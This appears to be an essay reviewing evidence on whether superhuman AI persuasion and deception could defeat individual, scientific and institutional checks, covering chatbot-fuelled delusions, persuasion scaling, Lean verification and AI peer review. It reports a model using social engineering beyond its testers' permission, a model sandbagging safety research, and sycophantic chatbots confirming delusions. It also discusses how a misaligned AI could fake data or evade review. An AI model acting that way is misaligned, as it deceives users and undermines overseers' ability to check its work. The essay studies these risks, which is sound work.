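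It is much harder to say whether the chatbot caused any of this, because the girl was also physically ill. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media contained coded messages for him when he started treatment, and who only later spent evenings alone with a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reports that the clinicians considered the chatbot one factor among several. It also says the chatbot affected how the patient engaged with treatment, which means it was competing with professional advice.

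"AI psychosis" is not an established diagnosis, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the existing evidence can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that people with psychosis have built new technologies into their delusions for over a century. Unlike a radio, however, a chatbot can answer a person's questions about the delusion. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on conversations from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that the models still behaved in ways typical of those spirals, so withdrawing one flattering update evidently hadn't solved the problem.

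The evidence that AI-written creeds are spreading from person to person is weaker still. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why people might come to welcome AI replacing humanity, argues that online spaces without moderators favour chatbot personas that claim to be conscious or make people feel protective. People help these personas more, so more copies of them appear. The essay includes in this group the so-called spiral personas, which often promote partnership between humans and AI along with grand theories of history. A persona could spread this way without planning to, as a chain letter does.

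This is a reasonable mechanism, but the essay doesn't measure it. It asserts that some GPT-4o personas have persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, without saying how many. One reader objected that a very similar essay could explain the spread of concern about AI safety. Anthropic's study found conversations in which Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were prophets or divine beings, but it doesn't show anyone else adopting those beliefs.

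### Does any of this amount to power?

*The Emotional Implications of the AI Risk Report 2026* (2026) reports that a study by OpenAI and MIT found growing emotional dependency in about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people. Sceptics can point out that this share is tiny, but how reassuring that is depends on what an AI would need from these users. Half a million scattered people can't win an election, though they could provide a great deal of money or labour.

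They can also point out that OpenAI corrected its mistake quickly. That is good evidence that society can expose and stop crude flattery, at least when the developer is willing to act. But OpenAI was responding to its customers both when it withdrew the flattering update and when it brought GPT-4o back. Customer pressure protects people only from behaviour they dislike, and many people like being agreed with.

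People may not learn to protect themselves either. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* proposes that users become properly cautious only after an AI has fooled them and they have felt the consequences, though its author hasn't tested this rigorously. Users whom an AI flatters may never realise they were fooled. In Anthropic's study, most users who acted on a false belief went on believing it.

There is much less evidence that attachment changes beliefs or actions that would give an AI power. In the four-week study, relationship-seeking chatbots raised people's belief that AI really is conscious by 4.9 points compared with the cold versions, while a single conversation had no detectable effect. The shift is small, though it could eventually matter for laws on AI rights. The friendlier versions also sometimes claimed to have experiences, which is a kind of argument. Anthropic found that users who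 were attached to Claude or treated it as an authority were more likely to show signs of actual harm, but loneliness or illness could explain both the harm and how these users related to Claude.

Familiarity alone doesn't seem to make an AI much more persuasive, since the hidden assistant in the eight-week field experiment barely changed the opinions of people who had already used the service for a month. But those people had no particular reason to become attached to it. Researchers could combine the two designs by giving people a warm or a cold chatbot for several weeks and then having it ask for something that matters, such as a signature against a law restricting AI. If the warm chatbot got no more signatures than the cold one, attachment would look more like a harm to individual users than a way for an AI to gain power.

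## How much more persuasive could a superhuman AI be?

Researchers have tested only models that existed by 2026, and a superhuman AI would be more persuasive than those. How much more depends on whether there is a limit to how persuasive a speaker can be. If the best possible speaker could do only slightly better than a champion debater, society's long experience of human persuaders is a fair guide to how its defences would cope, but it is a poor guide if the gap could be large.

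### Bigger models and better training

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues provide unusually good evidence on how persuasiveness grows with training computation, because they compared 17 models trained with very different amounts of it. Each tenfold increase in computation was associated with a rise of 1.59 points in persuasive effect on the 100-point opinion scale (95 per cent interval 1.07 to 2.13). The rise was similar, at 1.83 points, among models that the researchers had given identical further training.

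This growth is logarithmic, so multiplying the computation by a fixed factor adds a fixed number of points. The leading models of the time moved opinion by about 10.6 points, so the curve predicts 12.2 points with ten times the computation and 13.8 with a hundred times. Doubling the effect to 21.2 points would take about 4.6 million times the computation.

A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, but each equal gain takes ten times as much computation as the last. Persuasiveness could still grow fairly quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computation used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, which would add roughly one point of persuasion a year. It also estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of three each year. If that helps as much as adding the equivalent computation,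 the gain is nearly two points a year and the persuasive effect would double in about six years, though nobody has tested the curve anywhere near that far out.

Size was also a poor predictor of persuasiveness among models that companies had already prepared for the market. Among these models, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a rise of only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85.

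| Model in Hackenburg and colleagues | Estimated computation, relative to GPT-4o | Average effect, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | about 12 | 9.1 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in their post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* notes that this exceeds the gain the curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. A jump like this is a bigger problem for early warning than the slow curve, because people who tracked only the size of models would not have expected it.

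Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive on purpose. Training them to copy the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment had no detectable effect. The researchers had more success when they used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would shift the listener's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two openly available models, and made the smaller one about as persuasive as much larger commercial models.

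With the leading commercial models, the same method added only 0.6 points to an effect of 9.8. This could be an early sign of a ceiling, but the researchers suggest that these models reply so consistently that choosing among 12 replies makes little difference. Picking the best draft is also a mild form of training, since it doesn't change the model itself. A popular chatbot holds 56,000 conversations within minutes, and a company that trained one directly on whether users followed its suggestions might make it much more persuasive.

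### What people keep to themselves

Influencing people takes more than arguing well. A negotiator or con artist also has to work out what others want and what they would rather not say. The AI Security Institute tested 35 models from 2024 to 2026 on inferring what people hide in conversation and reports that models can do this.

This skill could matter even though tailoring arguments to individuals added so little. Those arguments were about public policy, whereas an offer or a threat has to fit the person. A house buyer who must move by Friday loses most of her bargaining power once the seller guesses her deadline. An AI that noticed an official becoming suspicious could drop the subject before the official told anybody, which would make a warning less likely.

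The institute also describes an incident from its own testing in the summer of 2026. A model trying to solve a cyber security challenge went beyond what its testers had allowed and used social engineering, which means tricking or talking people into helping an attack. Although nobody had asked it to persuade anyone, one of the methods it tried was to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

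### A judge who reasons perfectly

Suppose an AI faced a listener who couldn't be flattered or tired out and who changed her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how far a speaker could steer such a listener.

In their example, a judge thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a defendant is guilty, and she convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can choose which investigation to run, but the judge knows his choice, and he must report the result truthfully.

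If he runs no investigation, the judge stays at 0.3 and acquits. If he runs one that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. His best choice is an investigation that always implicates a guilty defendant and also implicates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 such defendants, the results look like this:

| | Implicated | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
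| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| All defendants | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When the investigation implicates someone, the judge works out that the probability of guilt is exactly 0.5, so she convicts. The prosecutor wins 60 per cent of his cases, although the judge knows that only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty.

Nobody lied to her and she reasoned correctly, but the investigation didn't reduce her errors. If she had acquitted everybody, she would have freed 30 guilty defendants in every 100 cases. After the investigation, she instead convicts 30 innocent ones. Neither epistemic vigilance nor checking the report would have helped her, because the report was true. GPT-4o did a cruder version of this when it used true facts to promote conspiracy theories.

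The prosecutor can't win convictions in more than 60 per cent of cases, however clever he is. Before the investigation, the judge must expect her belief afterwards to average 0.3, the value she starts with, since otherwise she should have changed her mind already. If she convicts in a share *q* of cases, her belief is at least 0.5 in those and at least zero in the rest, so its average is at least 0.5*q*. Since that average is 0.3, 0.5*q* ≤ 0.3 and *q* ≤ 0.6.

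More generally, if a listener starts with belief *p* and acts only when her belief reaches a higher threshold *t*, the speaker can get her to act at most *p*/*t* of the time. If the judge had to be 90 per cent sure of guilt to convict, the prosecutor could win only 33 per cent of his cases, barely more than the share of defendants who are guilty. A listener who starts 1 per cent confident and needs to reach 50 per cent will act at most 2 per cent of the time. People who demand strong evidence before drastic action therefore have some protection even against a superhuman speaker.

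That protection depends on the judge knowing how the prosecutor chose his evidence. Suppose the prosecutor secretly runs the same investigation up to three times, with independent chance errors each time, and reports only a result that implicates the defendant, while the judge believes he ran it once. Each innocent defendant then has about an 81 per cent chance of being implicated, and the conviction rate rises to 87 per cent. With up to ten secret attempts, the conviction rate is over 99 per cent. Someone talking to an AI assistant is usually in this judge's position, because the assistant may mention five facts out of a thousand it considered without the user knowing how it chose them.

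### Offers worth accepting

The judge's threshold was fixed, but a speaker can also change what a listener would gain by saying yes. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them the evidence. On this view, honest persuasion sets a minimum for how persuasive an AI could be, and for a sufficiently intelligent AI that minimum would probably be well above human ability.

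Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became leader of the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s. The job had little formal power, and the previous two leaders had lost their seats. Senators received committee places largely by seniority, which often left them with places they didn't particularly want. Johnson treated all 203 places as tradable and persuaded senators to swap. He also learned who needed campaign money and who needed to be seen voting a certain way. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they came to depend on his deals.

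An AI could do this on a much larger scale. The Senate then had 96 members, so there were 4,560 possible pairs for a deal. An AI with a million users would have about 500 billion. Most of those pairs would have nothing to offer each other, but the AI could search through them, and each successful deal would give it more information and goodwill for the next.

This is a problem for the immune-system objection because there is nothing for the defences to detect. Each person checks the offer, finds it sound and benefits from accepting it. They may all dislike how powerful the AI is becoming, but anyone who refuses loses the benefit and does almost nothing to stop the others from accepting. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* similarly argues that trusting the AI will usually be in people's interest, unlike buying something they don't need from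 a pushy salesman. The question is then whether they will notice when a piece of advice is occasionally off, and care enough to pursue it.

Johnson's trades also had limits. He needed the senators to have something to exchange, and he couldn't get them to vote for whatever he liked. An AI that relied entirely on honest deals would be stuck whenever no deal served both its own aims and somebody else's. Few people would knowingly help disable the controls on such an AI in return for a better job, though some might if the AI had described the controls as a nuisance.

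### Linch's case for worry

Elon Musk wrote in October 2026, in a post that Tadepalli reproduces, that many people are "going to get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences". "One-shotted" means defeated in a single attempt, and the phrase suggests something close to hypnosis.

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026), a researcher at Forethought, thinks AI persuasion could be dangerous without a trick that works on everybody. Linch sorts persuasive ability into four admittedly crude tiers: the median human, the median professional doing their own job, the best humans, and superhuman persuasion. The best humans include Bill Clinton talking politics in person and Zhou Enlai conducting diplomacy. A superhuman persuader would be meaningfully better than the best humans on several important dimensions. An AI substantially better than Clinton at politics would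 therefore count as superhuman, even if some people could resist it.

Linch estimates that mid-2026 models are more persuasive than professionals but less persuasive than the best humans in laboratory tests, and that outside the lab they fall between ordinary people and professionals. One reason for the lower estimate is that people in persuasion-heavy industries seem to use language models about as much as other office workers do. If the models were as good at selling as they are at programming, sales teams would presumably have adopted them as eagerly as software engineers have.

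Laboratory tests may also understate what a model can do, because researchers have to behave ethically. OpenAI had raters compare arguments by GPT-4o with human ones from the ChangeMyView forum, and the model scored around the 78th percentile. The Zurich researchers' covert accounts, which also used GPT-4o, reached the 98th percentile on the forum itself, as Linch notes in an earlier article. The two percentiles measure different things, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the accounts' invented identities.

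The wide range of persuasive ability among humans is a reason to expect that an AI could exceed the best of them. If ordinary variation in upbringing and talent can produce someone as persuasive as Bill Clinton, it would be quite a coincidence if he had also reached the limit of what is possible. The greatest persuaders also tend to excel in one setting, such as television or private negotiation, and an AI might combine their strengths.

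An AI would also have far more time than a human persuader. A politician who gave each voter ten minutes, for ten hours a day, would need about 46 years to reach a million people. An AI could talk to all of them in one afternoon and remember every conversation. The listeners would have no more time than before, and might feel they had less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a century of technological progress compressed into ten years, and compares it to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People with so little time would probably rely more on whichever adviser answered fastest.

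Linch's idea of persuasion includes changing what people expect others to do. Suppose each general in an army will join a coup only if the others do. An AI that convinces each general that the rest have agreed can make that claim true, so any general who checked afterwards would find it accurate.

Sceptics can reply that history exaggerates the skill of great persuaders. If 1,000 equally gifted politicians each had an even chance of winning every contest, about one of them would win ten in a row and look like a genius. Repeating that success in a very different political system would be better evidence of general talent, but few leaders have done so. There was also hardly any difference between individuals within each human group in the debater experiments. Johnson's career supports Linch better, since his methods plainly explain much of his success, but a single career can't show how much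 further the same methods would go.

Evidence in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research made Linch somewhat less confident that superhuman persuasion would arrive before fully automated research. This is nearly the reverse of Altman's 2023 prediction that superhuman persuasion would come well before general intelligence. If Linch is right, the first superhuman persuader may also be a superhuman researcher, and might have less need to persuade anyone.

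### Why the gains might run out

Evolution may already have made the easy improvements to persuasion. One commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do* argues that persuading others has long helped people to have children, so selection has worked on it much harder than on mathematics, and AI should overtake humans at mathematics first. The commenter then doubts this, because language models already write persuasive legal arguments and forum comments. I find the doubt more convincing. Evolution worked on running for even longer, and cars are still faster than cheetahs. It also shaped people to persuade a few acquaintances face to face, and it could never have given anyone the ability to hold a million conversations at once.

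Human reading speed is a firmer limit, because the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested beat the debaters largely by writing more. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so they can't take in much more than 3,400 words in a 14-minute chat. Once an AI writes that much, it can become more persuasive only by choosing better words, and at equal length the tested AI was no more persuasive than a coached champion debater. This seems to me the best evidence that there is a limit to how persuasive short political conversations can be, and that current models may not be very far below it.

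The opinion scale also has a ceiling, because someone who starts at 70 out of 100 can't rise by more than 30 points. Neither limit applies to an adviser people consult every day for years. Deals and friendships take time to build, and no experiment has followed either for long enough to see whether the returns diminish.

Rival persuaders could limit an AI's influence even if its persuasive ability were unlimited. In the courtroom example, suppose a defence lawyer can order a further test that always shows whether a defendant is guilty. She uses it on the 60 defendants whom the prosecutor's investigation implicated, the 30 innocent ones go free, and the conviction rate falls from 60 per cent to 30. Competition among AI systems might work similarly. Binder suggests that rival AIs would have to make better offers, and that people might have a "guardian-angel AI" to compare those offers.

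A defence lawyer helps the judge only because she wants a different verdict from the prosecutor and the judge hears her. Two assistants built on the same model may leave out the same facts. The contest could also become lopsided, because, as Binder points out, an AI with slightly better deals could spend the proceeds on finding still better ones, until small advantages added up to a single winner. Rivals are therefore a good defence only against an AI that is a little ahead of them.

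People can also ignore an AI's arguments. If they know it can make a convincing case for almost anything, they should treat a convincing case as weak evidence that a claim is true. Suppose it can make one for 99 per cent of true claims and 90 per cent of false ones. Someone who first thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false should then be only about 52 per cent confident in it after hearing a convincing case. Past a certain point, becoming known for arguing well would make an AI less persuasive to anyone who reasoned this way.

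People can use this defence only if they know what they are dealing with. The readers of ChangeMyView didn't know they were arguing with a machine, and an AI trying to stay influential would have good reason to seem helpful and slightly dull. A patient who refused to hear an AI's diagnosis, or a company that ignored its advice while competitors followed it, would also give up real benefits to avoid a danger they couldn't see. They could keep many of those benefits by accepting only advice that they or somebody else could check.

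## Can science check what an AI tells it?

The sceptics' second premise is that researchers test claims, so false ones eventually fail. How much protection this gives depends on how much time and effort a test takes. If an AI reports that 8,051 equals 83 times 97, anyone with a pencil can confirm it in seconds, whether or not the AI is honest. If it reports that a new drug prevents strokes, somebody has to give the drug to thousands of patients and wait for years.

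### Proofs a computer can check

Mathematicians can leave part of the checking to a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Lean breaks a proof into elementary steps, and a fairly small program, the kernel, checks that each step obeys fixed rules of logic.

For example, the kernel can check that 2 + 2 = 4. We can define 1 as the number after 0, 2 as the number after 1, and so on. Addition needs two rules. Adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged, and adding the number after *m* gives the number after the result of adding *m*. The kernel applies the second rule twice and the first rule once to get the number after the number after 2, then confirms that this is 4. A research proof may take millions of steps, but each is about as simple as these.

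People may need years to find a proof, but Lean's kernel, the program that verifies proofs, only has to check each step, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. An AI can't get a flawed proof accepted through flattery or by making many plausible claims. Lean rejects a proof with one wrong step, even if a million others are right.

The kernel can contain mistakes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions a bug that undermined Lean's guarantee never to accept a proof of a false statement. A superhuman AI might look for more such bugs. But mathematicians can run the same proof through a second kernel written by other programmers, and a bogus proof would then have to exploit flaws in both kernels.

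Lean also can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a faulty version that allows 0, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous. For example, someone might announce a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, and Lean would accept it even if the formal statement were only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid knew.

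OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, according to Xena, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader told that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed so. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries.

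Reading a theorem's statement can be a big job in itself. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its writer had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional cases. It argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would usually make the theorem false. That reasoning works well for honest mistakes, but a dishonest AI could look for a wrong definition that kept the theorem provable.

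Even running the check can require help. Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code. Xena's author ran out of memory while checking the code and finished on a 96-core machine that Anthropic provided. Anyone who suspected Anthropic's AI of cheating would want to run the check on a different machine.

### The Yang–Mills review

Checking that a proof is valid doesn't establish that it proves the right theorem, as an example from the mathematics of particle physics shows. In July 2025, Washburn told the Lean community about a proof of the Yang–Mills existence and mass gap problem, with no missing steps or added axioms (*New Member*, 2025). The proof relied on "Recognition Science", Washburn's own framework. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a framework's definitions, but only people who know the physics can decide whether those definitions describe Yang–Mills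 theory.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof, checked in Lean, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that the theory physicists use for the carriers of the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined. A committee of five experts, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, agreed to examine the proof before releasing it. One member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem that the result is part of, so few people were better placed to say what the theorem should state.

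On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions in the Lean code with standard ones. By 25 November they had found that the theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the AI had constructed Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

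Nothing suggests that the weak theorem was a trick, but a misaligned AI could use the same gap deliberately. The kernel would have accepted the theorem either way. It took specialists to notice the problem, and they needed about a month for one result. Few fields could assemble enough specialists to do this for every important theorem in a batch of 722 papers.

Douglas and colleagues also complained that OpenAI's material didn't properly credit the earlier work behind the construction. Lean can't check whether sources are properly credited. An AI that presented borrowed ideas as its own could win trust it hadn't earned. Missing credit also makes checking harder, because reviewers can't tell as easily which parts other people have already examined.

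The committee's decision to hold back the proof was controversial. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the written version ran to 1,147 pages and that mathematicians were pressing for publication. On 25 November the committee released all its remaining OpenAI material, marked as unassessed. It still thought a short, fixed delay was valuable, but wanted physicists to settle the policy in an open discussion first. Publishing early lets many more people look for mistakes, but it also lets people rely on a result before anyone has finished checking it.

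### Arguments nobody can follow to the end

Most scientific arguments contain steps that nobody has written in Lean, such as "this effect is small enough to ignore", and a person has to judge each one. Three papers without Lean code in OpenAI's mathematics collection had a sign error (a plus where there should have been a minus, or the reverse), and all three were retracted within weeks. Ordinary checking caught the mistake, but nobody had tried to hide it.

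In 2020 the AI safety researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a worse case, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. They were studying debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. They hoped an honest AI could defeat a dishonest one by pointing to the faulty step in its argument, but they realised that the honest AI might know an argument was wrong without being able to find the fault.

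Suppose a dishonest AI wants to convince a judge that a 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so an honest AI can know that at least one of the thousand claims is false. But it may have no practical way to find out which. If only one range contains a factor, a judge who picks a range at random has a one in a thousand chance of picking the false claim.

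A judge who could run the quick test would settle the matter. The problem arises when the judge has no such test and must rely on the argument. The honest AI can still say that one step is wrong and that it doesn't know which, but a dishonest AI could say the same about a sound argument. The judge would have no good way to tell the two situations apart.

Judges could protect themselves by rejecting long informal arguments. If each of a thousand steps has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors. But this rule would also reject many true conclusions, including some that people badly need. Where possible, it makes more sense to test the conclusion directly, as engineers do when they load a bridge instead of relying entirely on calculations.

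### How well science caught errors before AI

Checks on research were patchy long before AI wrote any of it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which experimenters planted errors in a manuscript and sent it to expert reviewers. The reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors, and training the reviewers helped little.

The same paper describes a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code behind 204 randomly chosen *Science* articles. They could reproduce the results of only 26 per cent. Many of the other papers may have been correct, since missing data or code doesn't make a finding false, but outsiders couldn't confirm them. Journals retract at most a few papers per thousand, so they probably leave many errors in print.

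Rerunning an author's analysis also can't expose invented data, because the same invented numbers give the same answer. Around 2000, Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, published spectacular results on tiny electronic devices. Other laboratories couldn't repeat them, but that might only have meant that they lacked his skill. The fraud was exposed in 2002, after physicists noticed the same random noise in graphs of supposedly different experiments. An AI that invented data could easily avoid this mistake by generating new noise for every graph.

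### Too many papers to read

AI has greatly increased the number of papers that people have to check. arXiv is a website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, usually before formal review. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators.

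On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris called this a stopgap while arXiv improved its moderation and worked out what to expect of authors who use AI. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the members of a large collaboration could take turns submitting.

Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose only about 1 per cent, compared with nearly 3 per cent a month over the previous two years. The cap may have slowed growth slightly, but one month is too little to tell. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each could produce the October total without breaking the rule.

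Formal peer review is more thorough than arXiv's moderation, but luck plays a large part in it. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent some submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23 per cent of them, according to *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026). A dishonest author can exploit this by submitting a rejected paper elsewhere. A bad paper with a 30 per cent chance of acceptance at each conference has a 66 per cent chance of getting into at least one of three.

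Some reviewers now leave the reading to AI. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that detection software flagged 21 per cent of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, another major AI conference, as entirely AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes, but even half that share would be about 8,000 reviews.

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI reviewers would accept fraudulent research. They had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never happened, using one or more of five tricks. Three older OpenAI models reviewed the papers. The researchers set two pass marks using real ICLR submissions. At the stricter mark, the AI reviewers would have accepted roughly the same share of real papers as the conference did, about 32 per cent. At the looser mark, real papers had at least an even chance of being accepted by the human reviewers.

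| Trick in Jiang and colleagues | Accepted, stricter mark | Accepted, looser mark | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectacular results | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Impressive-looking statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
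| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The reviewers often noticed that something was wrong and recommended the paper anyway. When the researchers told them to look for fabrication, at least one reviewer raised concerns about 86 per cent of papers in a half-real, half-fake sample, up from 57 per cent. Yet the share of papers they accepted at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28 to 44 per cent. The best model correctly distinguished real papers from fake ones 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

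*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out that the 82 per cent figure is not a real conference's acceptance rate. No human read the fake papers, and newer AI reviewers are probably better. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak had created all seven of the missed errors by deleting information. An AI might therefore mislead reviewers more easily by leaving something out than by writing something false.

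Papers by AI systems that actually try to do research seem much easier to reject. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an AI reviewer accepted 41 per cent of papers by Claude Code and smaller shares of those by three other systems. It accepted 52 per cent of human papers that ICLR had rejected. The contrast with *BadScientist* makes some sense, because an author who invents experiments can choose any result instead of having to report what happened.

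AI-run research can also go wrong in ways that a finished paper doesn't reveal. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found four such faults in AI research systems, including choosing which result to report after seeing them all. If a system tries 20 useless methods, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking good by luck, it has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one to write up. A reviewer who sees only that method can't tell that the system tried 19 others.

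Audits of research are much more accurate when they include records of how the work was done. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a test in which audits were right 53.7 per cent of the time when based on the manuscript alone, and 81.5 per cent of the time when they also used records from the research process. A misaligned AI might falsify those records, so they would have to come from a system it couldn't edit.

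### Waiting for the laboratory

AI can write a hypothesis about ageing in seconds, but testing it in mice still means waiting for them to age. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

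Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. The survey also didn't measure whether the untested hypotheses were any good, and a backlog of bad ideas would be much less worrying than one of promising cures.

Checking uses up some of the time that AI saves. Among the scientists who saved time, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. For someone who saved seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and three quarters. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu calls this a "verification tax" and doesn't expect better models to eliminate it, because clinical tests and repeated experiments are part of the scientific method.

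How often scientists check is less clear. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (*Science at the Frontier*, 2026) analysed messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists and found that the scientists followed up on its output after about a third of requests. These follow-ups included asking for clarification or changes as well as checking. The scientists may also have checked answers elsewhere, in a laboratory or a textbook, where OpenAI couldn't see them do it.

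The bottleneck slows an AI down, since a false claim about a drug has to wait for the same trial as a true one. But it also gives influence to whoever decides what to test. If a laboratory can test only ten ideas out of a thousand, an AI that ranks them can steer the laboratory's research without faking any results. The laboratory wouldn't test an idea ranked 900th, so that idea couldn't produce a surprising result that made anyone suspicious. Liao and colleagues report that scientists already often ask ChatGPT what to investigate, and Codreanu expects AI to help choose among untested hypotheses.

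### What an AI could and could not fake

An AI would find it very hard to fake a Lean proof whose statement is short and uses definitions that many mathematicians have read. The same goes for the factors of a number, or a prediction that others will soon test, such as the strength of a new alloy that any good laboratory could make in a week. Being more persuasive wouldn't help the AI with claims like these, so sceptics have a good case that society's defences would stop even a superhuman AI from passing off a false one.

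But such checks stop only false claims. An AI could build a reputation on sound proofs, then use that reputation to recommend a policy that nobody can check with a proof. A laboratory could also confirm that a recipe for a dangerous virus works without learning why the AI wanted someone to make it.

Experimental data that only the AI has collected would be much easier to fake, especially if repeating the experiment would cost millions. Long informal arguments and statistical results chosen from many unreported attempts would also be much easier to fake. An AI could even more easily claim to have looked for something and found nothing, because somebody usually has to repeat a search properly to discover that it was not thorough. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research tasks without saying so. The model completed about 10 per cent of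 graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16 per cent when similar work was framed as improving AI's capabilities.

How long these frauds would last depends on what people do with the results. If other researchers build on a fake discovery, their own experiments will fail, and they will probably trace the failures back to it within a few years. A false report that an AI system has no dangerous flaws could go undetected much longer, because people who believed it would have little reason to check the system again.

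## Do institutions notice harmful AI behaviour and act in time?

When something harmful gets past individuals and scientific review, a company, regulator, court or newspaper may still catch it. This is the sceptics' third premise, and it depends on four steps. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, attribute it to the AI system responsible, decide that it calls for a response, and act. The delays add up, so a company gains little from being able to shut down a model within an hour if it takes three months to notice the problem. Each step can also fail, and if each independently succeeds 80 per cent of the time, all four succeed only 41 per cent of the time.

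Madoff's fraud shows how long an institution can take to decide to act, even after someone has noticed the problem and named the culprit. In May 2000 a financial analyst, Harry Markopolos, told the American financial regulator that Madoff's returns were too good to be real, and he kept sending evidence for years. The regulator examined Madoff's firm more than once and missed the fraud, which lasted until December 2008, over eight years after Markopolos's first warning.

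Several incidents in 2026 make it possible to time the same steps for AI.

### A false tip to the police

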